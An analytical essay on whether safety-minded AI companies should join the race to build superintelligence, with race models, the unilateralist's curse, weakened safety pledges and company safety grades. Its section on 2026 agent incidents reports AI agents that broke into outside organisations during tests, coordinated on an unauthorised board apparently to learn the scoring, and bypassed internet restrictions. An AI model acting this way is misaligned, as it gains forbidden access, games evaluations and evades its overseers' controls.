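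Anthropic restated its position in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its models to have. It wrote that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves". According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company explained that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

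Altman's argument in 2015 was about who builds advanced AI first, so it holds only if the careful developer has a decent chance of winning. Anthropic's argument about research requires only access to models near the frontier, which a company can have without leading.

### A test for entering the race

Both arguments can be put to the same test. Let r_other be the risk of catastrophe if one of the existing developers leads, and r_own the risk if the careful newcomer leads. Let a be the chance that entering puts the newcomer in the lead, and let Δ be the risk that its entry adds by making the race faster. Without the newcomer, the risk is r_other. With it, the risk is

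a × r_own + (1 − a) × r_other + Δ

so entry lowers the risk only if

a × (r_other − r_own) > Δ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer has a 25% chance of leading, and that the risk is 30% if another developer leads and 20% if the newcomer does. The newcomer's greater safety then lowers the expected risk by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points, so entry does net harm if the faster race adds more than 2.5 points. The threshold is this low because the newcomer's safety helps only in the one case in four where it leads, while the faster race adds risk whoever leads.

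That limit is easy to exceed. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, as in one of the examples on waiting, then bringing superintelligence forward by a year raises a 30% risk to about 33%. With these numbers, the newcomer does more harm than good if its entry brings superintelligence forward by more than about nine months.

The test so far leaves out the newcomer's effect on rivals that stay ahead of it. Suppose its research, example and lobbying lower the risk by 2 points whenever somebody else leads. With a 75% chance of that, the benefit grows by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points, and the newcomer could add up to 4 points of risk, instead of 2.5, before doing more harm than good. If its chance of leading is only 5%, most of the benefit comes from this influence. The newcomer could then reasonably stay somewhat behind the leaders, which would also put less pressure on them. A commenter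 in *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the 2023 document, reported hearing an Anthropic employee describe roughly that aim.

Anthropic wrote in a 2023 document that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. But it did not estimate how much its presence would speed up the race, or explain why rivals would copy its precautions. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Andy Matuschak calls it "awfully unpersuasive on AI risk" for this reason. He points out that founders, funders and employees would have strong incentives to go faster, and asks whether other laboratories would pay any attention to published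 safety work.

It is easy to misapply the test in the newcomer's favour in two ways. First, unless the leader can stop everyone else, other companies will build their own superintelligence soon afterwards, so r_own has to include the danger from those later systems. Second, the test compares entering with doing nothing, but the same people could have spent their time and money campaigning for regulation or doing safety research elsewhere. If that would have lowered the risk by 3 points, entry has to lower it by more than 3 points to be the right choice.

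### How a race erodes safety

The term Δ covers the danger from competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this danger could arise when n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

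A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose all teams have chosen safety s, and one of them considers cutting it by a small amount ε:

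- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains s × e × ε/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. In those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. With two teams and μ and e both set to 1, the risk is 50%. Each team is doing the best it can given what the other does, but both would be better off if they could agree to be careful.

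The paper also solves the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everything. For μ = 1 the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

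More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. But the risk can fall with more teams when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Information also increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak will try to compensate by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can keep its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At any higher level, the team just behind would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the risk is 70%. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also has a drawback,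 because it makes trust and agreements harder to achieve. The model includes only information about capability, so its teams cannot check each other's precautions, whereas the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would check them.

Lower enmity reduces the risk a great deal. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, halving enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams. A founder who says it would be terrible for a particular rival to win is therefore describing one of the conditions that make the race dangerous, even if he is right about the rival. The paper recommends building trust between teams and encouraging mergers. OpenAI's founders did the opposite when they started a new laboratory to compete with Google.

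All the teams in the paper have the same motives, however, so it doesn't cover a newcomer that is more careful than the rest. Solving the simplest case again for two ordinary teams and a third that never gives up any safety, with μ and e at 1, gives a risk of 49.9%, compared with 50% without the third team. The careful team wins about 4% of the time, always safely, but the other two cut their precautions a little more because they have an extra competitor, and the two effects almost cancel. If the third team behaves like the other two, the risk rises to 67%. So a newcomer has to resist the pressure of the race completely just to avoid making things worse, and in the entry test, the care that lowers r_own also lowers a.

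Real races differ from the model in ways that could make them less dangerous. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that an AI system may need some safety to work at all, in which case teams would not gain by cutting all of it. The model also assumes a single decisive winner and leaves out customers, regulators, and accidents along the way that teams could learn from. Its percentages are not forecasts, but teams have an incentive to cut precautions whenever precautions take time and rivals gain by being first.

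### Why the most optimistic founder decides

In the race model, the trouble comes from teams that want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even when everybody wants only the common good. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it would be too harmful. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harm and goes ahead, and all twenty have to live with the result. The outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment in the group rather than the average one.

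If each of n actors has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten actors it is 65%. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from this comparison.

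The formula also partly supports the replaceability claim. If one of the five actors vows never to go ahead, the chance that anyone does falls only from 41% to 34%.

The founders could object that the curse assumes a project has the same value whoever carries it out, while they think it matters who builds superintelligence. But the curse would still apply to the decision to found another careful laboratory. Many people could have asked themselves whether their entry would lower the risk. Those who thought they would be the most careful, and worried least about speeding up the race, were the most likely to start companies. Even if they were all sincere, together they would have founded too many laboratories.

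To counteract this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. One way is to imagine being the most optimistic person in the group and ask whether the project still looks good. In their standard example, if only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people are each able to act, each should go ahead only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Another way is to decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the following February had settled on safety guidelines.

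A vote limited to those able to carry out the project would lean towards going ahead, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means. A vote among the heads of AI companies would have this problem, since it would leave out every researcher who decided against founding such a company.

There are good replies to the curse. The paper that introduced it concedes that much of what we now call progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their contemporaries, but adds that we may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the principle mainly on this concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that actors who allow for the effect largely escape it. The actors' errors may also be correlated. If all five have read the same books and share the same mistake, the chance that someone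 goes ahead is closer to 10% than to 41%.

The curse can also work in the other direction. When a project needs everyone's agreement, the person most pessimistic about it can block it. A pause among all frontier developers would need such agreement, so a single company that thinks the pause is a mistake could block it.

### When every newcomer tells the same story

Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Some of the people who joined him at OpenAI later left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and at one point proposed taking control of it, started xAI in 2023. He and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) says this is why they were racing to build a superintelligence that would share human interests. So the same fear has produced several companies that now compete with each other.

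The developers who make this argument cannot all be safer than each other, and the argument gets weaker each time one of them acts on it. In the earlier example, a newcomer could add up to 2.5 points of risk and still do no net harm. Suppose another careful company with a 20% risk already leads in half of the cases. The average risk without the newcomer is then 25%, so with the same 25% chance of leading, the newcomer could add only 1.25 points before doing net harm. In 2023, the commenter who reported Anthropic's aim to stay near the front was already worried that the two companies most associated with safety were speeding up AI development by racing each other.

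Defenders reply that an argument can be sound for one person even if others misuse it. People who have worked inside a rival company may know that it is careless, which gives them a better reason to build than a newcomer who merely suspects it. This is fair, but it makes the defence depend on evidence about particular companies, which outsiders usually can't see. Such judgments can easily go wrong, as they did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he spoke to colleagues and helped start the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

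Claiming that others will go ahead can also make it more likely that they do. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as a flat claim that others will build powerful AI regardless, and thus as a commitment to race. When the head of a leading developer makes this claim, his rivals have one more reason to expect that he will go ahead himself.

A company already in the field has to decide whether to leave. Leaving cannot undo the acceleration it has already caused, and its best staff might go straight to a competitor, so leaving may not help much even if entering was a mistake. Some critics reply that a company that shut down a hugely profitable business out of fear of human extinction would change public opinion more than any open letter. No frontier developer has tried this, so there is little evidence either way.

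### Whether safety research speeds things up

The founders count their safety research as a benefit, but the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks much of it increases the danger. His example in *ASI existential risk* (2025) is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s as alignment work. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. ChatGPT's success helped start a race funded by enormous sums of money.

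Nielsen expects this to keep happening because a system that does what its users want is also a better product. If he is right, alignment work adds to Δ, and more useful work adds more.

Nielsen also thinks many people misjudge where the danger lies. A superintelligence that obeys its users could still help one of them make a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A careful company can train its own models to refuse, but others can use the same methods to build models that don't. On this view, alignment is only one part of safety, and success at it may bring the other dangers sooner. Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic "have made human extinction or some similarly bad outcome more likely", though he adds that he desperately hopes to be wrong. He would prefer people to work on governance and defences outside the companies.

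Anthropic had already answered part of this in 2023. Researchers often debate whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was really safety research, and the company wrote, "We believe that it was." It argued that useful methods of this kind provide the foundation for controlling more capable models, and that showing their commercial value may encourage other developers to invest in safety. Both claims may be true, but they concern the benefit of the research, while Nielsen's complaint is about its harm. Comparing the two would require knowing how much later the race would have started without ChatGPT.

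His complaint also applies to some safety research more than to other safety research. A test that reveals when a model is deceiving its users may give a developer or a government a reason to stop, while a method that makes the model more helpful mostly gives them a reason to continue. A company that defends its existence with its research should therefore be able to say how much of that research could give someone a reason to stop.

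### Acts that nobody may commit

Some critics would reject the entry test even if a company passed it. Suppose several arsonists are planning to burn down a house with a family asleep inside. A man who expects them to succeed may not set a smaller fire first, even if the family is more likely to survive his. He ought to warn the family or call the police. In the same way, these critics say, nobody may build something with a substantial chance of killing everyone, even if others are trying to.

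Defenders answer that developers do not intend to kill anyone. Like Bostrom, they compare building AI to dangerous surgery. The comparison has the same problem of consent, because a company that lowers the world's risk from 30% to 28% has still exposed billions of people to its experiment without asking them.

A ban on imposing any risk would be too strict, since it would rule out driving a car. The objection therefore needs a threshold based on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether the people affected have agreed to the risk. It is hard to think of a reasonable threshold that allows a 10% chance of human extinction, but one could more easily allow training a model with little or no extinction risk, which is how even Hubinger and Coxon describe present models. So the moral objection is much stronger against building superintelligence than against everything an AI company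 does today, though today's work may lead to superintelligence.

Defenders can also point to cases where most people accept an exception to a rule because others are already breaking it. Soldiers may kill in a just war, and many people who hate nuclear weapons would not want their own country to give them up while hostile states kept theirs. The comparison works only if building AI protects people from those who would build it recklessly, which a superintelligence would not do if its makers could not control it.

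Someone who cares only about consequences can also accept a strict rule against joining a race to build something that may kill everyone. People who make exceptions for themselves tend to overrate their own carefulness, and the unilateralist's curse means that the most overconfident are the most likely to act. The results might therefore be better if everybody followed the rule than if each person worked out the entry test alone. However, the rule would also stop the rare newcomer who really would have made things safer.

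### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described two ways of looking at the problem in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on the blog Cold Takes. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who develops transformative AI first, since that government or company may make many of the crucial decisions. People who think this way often want to speed up the countries or laboratories they trust. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building it in a rush, whoever does it, so the priorities are to slow down, build trust between rivals and discourage heavy investment in AI.

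Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition. Helping the good side win is more exciting than helping everyone avoid a disaster nobody wants. People are too confident about who the good side is. And speeding up a favourite laboratory is lucrative, while slowing everyone down usually is not. All three worries apply to the founders' defence. The two frames can also be combined, since someone may want one careful country or company to hurry now so that it has a large enough lead to slow down later. That plan fails if its rivals speed up in response.

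How much weight each frame deserves depends largely on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance of alignment problems drastically worsening the future below 5% and others above 95%. If alignment is easy, almost any developer will manage it, and the remaining question is who should hold so much power. If it is practically impossible, even a careful developer will fail. A careful company makes the most difference to safety if alignment is solvable only with effort that its rivals would not make.

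Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2023, when it divided the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It expected its research to matter most in the intermediate ones. In the pessimistic ones, where safety is essentially unsolvable, it said that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems" and that its role would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. It also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that it should act as though it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In such a scenario, a careful company's system would be no less risky than anyone else's (r_own is no lower than r_other), so any acceleration fails the entry test, and the argument that others will build superintelligence anyway gives a careful company no reason to join them.

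## How cautious the companies that warn have been

The argument for letting a careful developer build depends on the developer being careful, and outsiders can check some of that. They can look at whether a company keeps or revises its pledges, whether it has held back a model it could have sold, how much it shows outside evaluators, and how soon it discloses that something has gone wrong. Independent graders also compare the companies with each other.

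All of these measures can mislead. A pledge to stop under some condition doesn't constrain a company until that condition is met. A company that tests its systems thoroughly will find more accidents than one that barely tests them, and if it publishes them it will seem more reckless. The best evidence of caution is a company voluntarily giving up time or money.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

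In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

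Few pledges address racing so directly. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that doesn't mind a rival's victory has no reason to cut its precautions. OpenAI was promising not to mind if a careful rival won. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

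In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had neither repeated the promise nor openly withdrawn it. Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" about it, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Anyone who believes this will be reluctant to unite the careful developers behind a single project. OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

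It would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. A company that thinks of itself as the safe one will seldom decide that a rival qualifies. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but the two companies have stayed so close in their progress that OpenAI could always deny that the condition applied.

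### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework for frontier AI, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into levels based on the ones for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", where scaling means making models more capable.

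Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In the March 2025 version, Anthropic (2025) still described the policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry ought to do. Most of the stricter safeguards are now on the industry list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

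Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Similarly, in the race model, when rivals know how capable the leader is, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

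Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in the July version it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Both statements leave the decision to the company's judgment at the time, which the original pledge was supposed to constrain.

### The reasons for the change and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that a developer that pauses alone leaves the least careful ones to set the pace, which is a version of its founders' argument for building AI. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

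Anthropic (2026) added that its test results had been less clear than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the models are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards for later models may be more than any single company can provide. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

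The old policy did push Anthropic to develop filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and the company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic, and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence for the founders' claim that a careful company can influence its rivals. Anthropic also checked its own compliance. According to Anthropic (2026), it admitted in 2024 to small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

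Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later change, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he said the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

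A reader in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. When this reader complained that Anthropic was breaking an earlier assurance not to push AI capabilities forward, employees had answered that any such assurance was vague, and that the company should be held to the scaling policy because it was the explicit commitment. Another reader said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

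The 2024 wording of the policy supports Karnofsky better than the 2023 wording does. Williams and Freund explain that the original escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So people who read the 2023 policy as a nearly unconditional promise read it correctly.

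Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also think the old incentives were a problem, because a company that must pause once it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to declare it. But they concede that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction.

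This mostly defends Anthropic's honesty. Version 3.0 was still a retreat from caution, because it removed the promise to stop in the situation where stopping is hardest. The timing also looks bad. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risks from models with aims of their own. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one. To its credit, it still published a report on that model's sabotage risk, and it now promises a broader risk report every three to six months.

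Other companies have retreated as well. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. It is hard to tell whether any did, since all four companies faced the same competition.

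### Whether Anthropic's founders sped up the race

Some critics think these pledges matter less than what the founders did before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that the company would have a lead.

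In January 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic also published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Competitors could use the paper to estimate how much better a model would get if they spent more on training it.

OpenAI encouraged rivals when it opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. But the leaders of Google and Meta held back until ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and Chinese investors also waited until then to spend heavily.

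This history weakens the claim that somebody else would have done it soon anyway, because according to Hao, nobody else committed comparable sums until ChatGPT had shown that they could pay off. But Amodei's group shares the responsibility with others. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the group had left, while Anthropic was holding back its own first model. Still, ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3 and the training with human feedback that Amodei had helped to develop.

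The founders very probably sped up AI development, but nobody knows by how much. Some critics guess that they brought a product like ChatGPT forward by several years. A much smaller effect could still be serious if it also made superintelligence arrive sooner. In the entry test, which used invented numbers, a speedup of nine months was enough to cancel out the benefit of a careful newcomer.

### The agent incidents of 2026

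In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express.

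On July 30, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

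Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities, as a cautious developer should, but both failed to contain the tests. OpenAI looks worse on disclosure, because the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Anthropic announced its own breaches, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. A competitor that reports no such incidents may have safer agents or may not have checked for incidents.

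### Pauses and withheld models

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it said on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

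On September 20 another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25 it had announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

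These decisions count against the idea that no company can stop alone. In July the Future of Life Institute had pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time, and none offered to go first. Within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their training without waiting for others. This shows that a company can manage a short pause when it has a strong enough reason. It doesn't refute the worry about falling behind, because pausing for a few weeks sets a company back much less than pausing for the years a real solution might take.

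Each company also paused only after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. A developer that fears a mistake it cannot correct would need to stop before making it.

Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model before the summer. Mythos found thousands of unknown weaknesses in nearly every major operating system and browser. In June the company released a more restricted successor, Fable 5, which the US Commerce Department ordered suspended within days, citing national security. OpenAI had already held back a model, GPT-2, in 2019.

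Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is perhaps the clearest example of a company losing business by being cautious, though it has little to do with superintelligence, and even here the record is mixed. When interviewers asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not violate Anthropic's rules because a human made the final decision.

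Zuckerberg, who rejects an industry-wide slowdown, said Meta delayed Muse because doing so was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and that it did not ask its rivals to do the same. He has a point about incentives, since no company wants to sell an agent that embarrasses it or harms its customers. A delayed product is therefore weak evidence that a company fears extinction, because a developer that expected no catastrophe might have made the same decision.

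### What outside evaluators can see

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. In November Mother Jones reported on an early test of such access. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 5 they concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI models.

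Readers could not check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so they must trust METR's judgment on one of the most important questions about recursive self-improvement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the data could have helped competitors speed up their research, which is a reasonable concern for someone who fears a race. OpenAI published richer data about itself that month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

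Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff employee-like access, but the company can decide how much of that access to continue. METR takes no money from AI companies. It disclosed that one of the report's co-authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and it has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw. Mother Jones notes that METR's staff are still far less independent under this arrangement than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them.

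Anthropic's scaling policy requires little outside review. Under version 3.0, Williams and Freund explain, an independent reviewer has to examine a risk report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it narrowed its promise to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees this to only 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version.

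METR's finding also bears on Amodei's call to slow down. METR did most of its work before or around the time of his essay, so its report cannot show that Anthropic ignored the call. But if capability at Anthropic really is growing twice as fast as before, the company would have to slow down considerably just to return to its earlier pace.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of the companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. These are the overall results and three of the six areas:

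| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
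| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

Anthropic came first in five areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tests more broadly and works with a wider range of outside testers. The industry was weakest in existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems, and the safety research it does or supports. Panel members called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that many of the companies' methods can detect a problem without preventing it.

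The index only covers evidence up to June 3, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's breaches or the pauses that followed. It also gives companies some credit for warning. The area on information sharing includes how openly a company discusses extreme risks, whether it supports safety regulation and whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company that warns the public will therefore score better even if it is no more careful in the laboratory.

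This doesn't explain the whole result, because the top four companies stay in the same order when information sharing is left out. The simple average of the other five grades is 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The panel may also be unusually strict, since Krueger wants an immediate moratorium, but strict grading would lower every company's marks and need not change the ranking.

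### Warnings and conduct side by side

The next table compares six developers' warnings with their pledges and conduct. It leaves out the three Chinese companies, whose leaders have played little part in this dispute. The rating of each warning's strength is a rough judgment based on what the company's leaders have said.

| Developer | Warning | Pledge | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very strong | Promised in 2023 to pause without adequate safeguards; dropped this in 2026 | Restricted Mythos; disclosed four hacking incidents; paused some training; overall grade C+ |
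| OpenAI | Strong | Promised in 2018 to assist a careful rival; left this out of its 2026 principles | Hugging Face attack; repeated training pauses; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; overall grade C |
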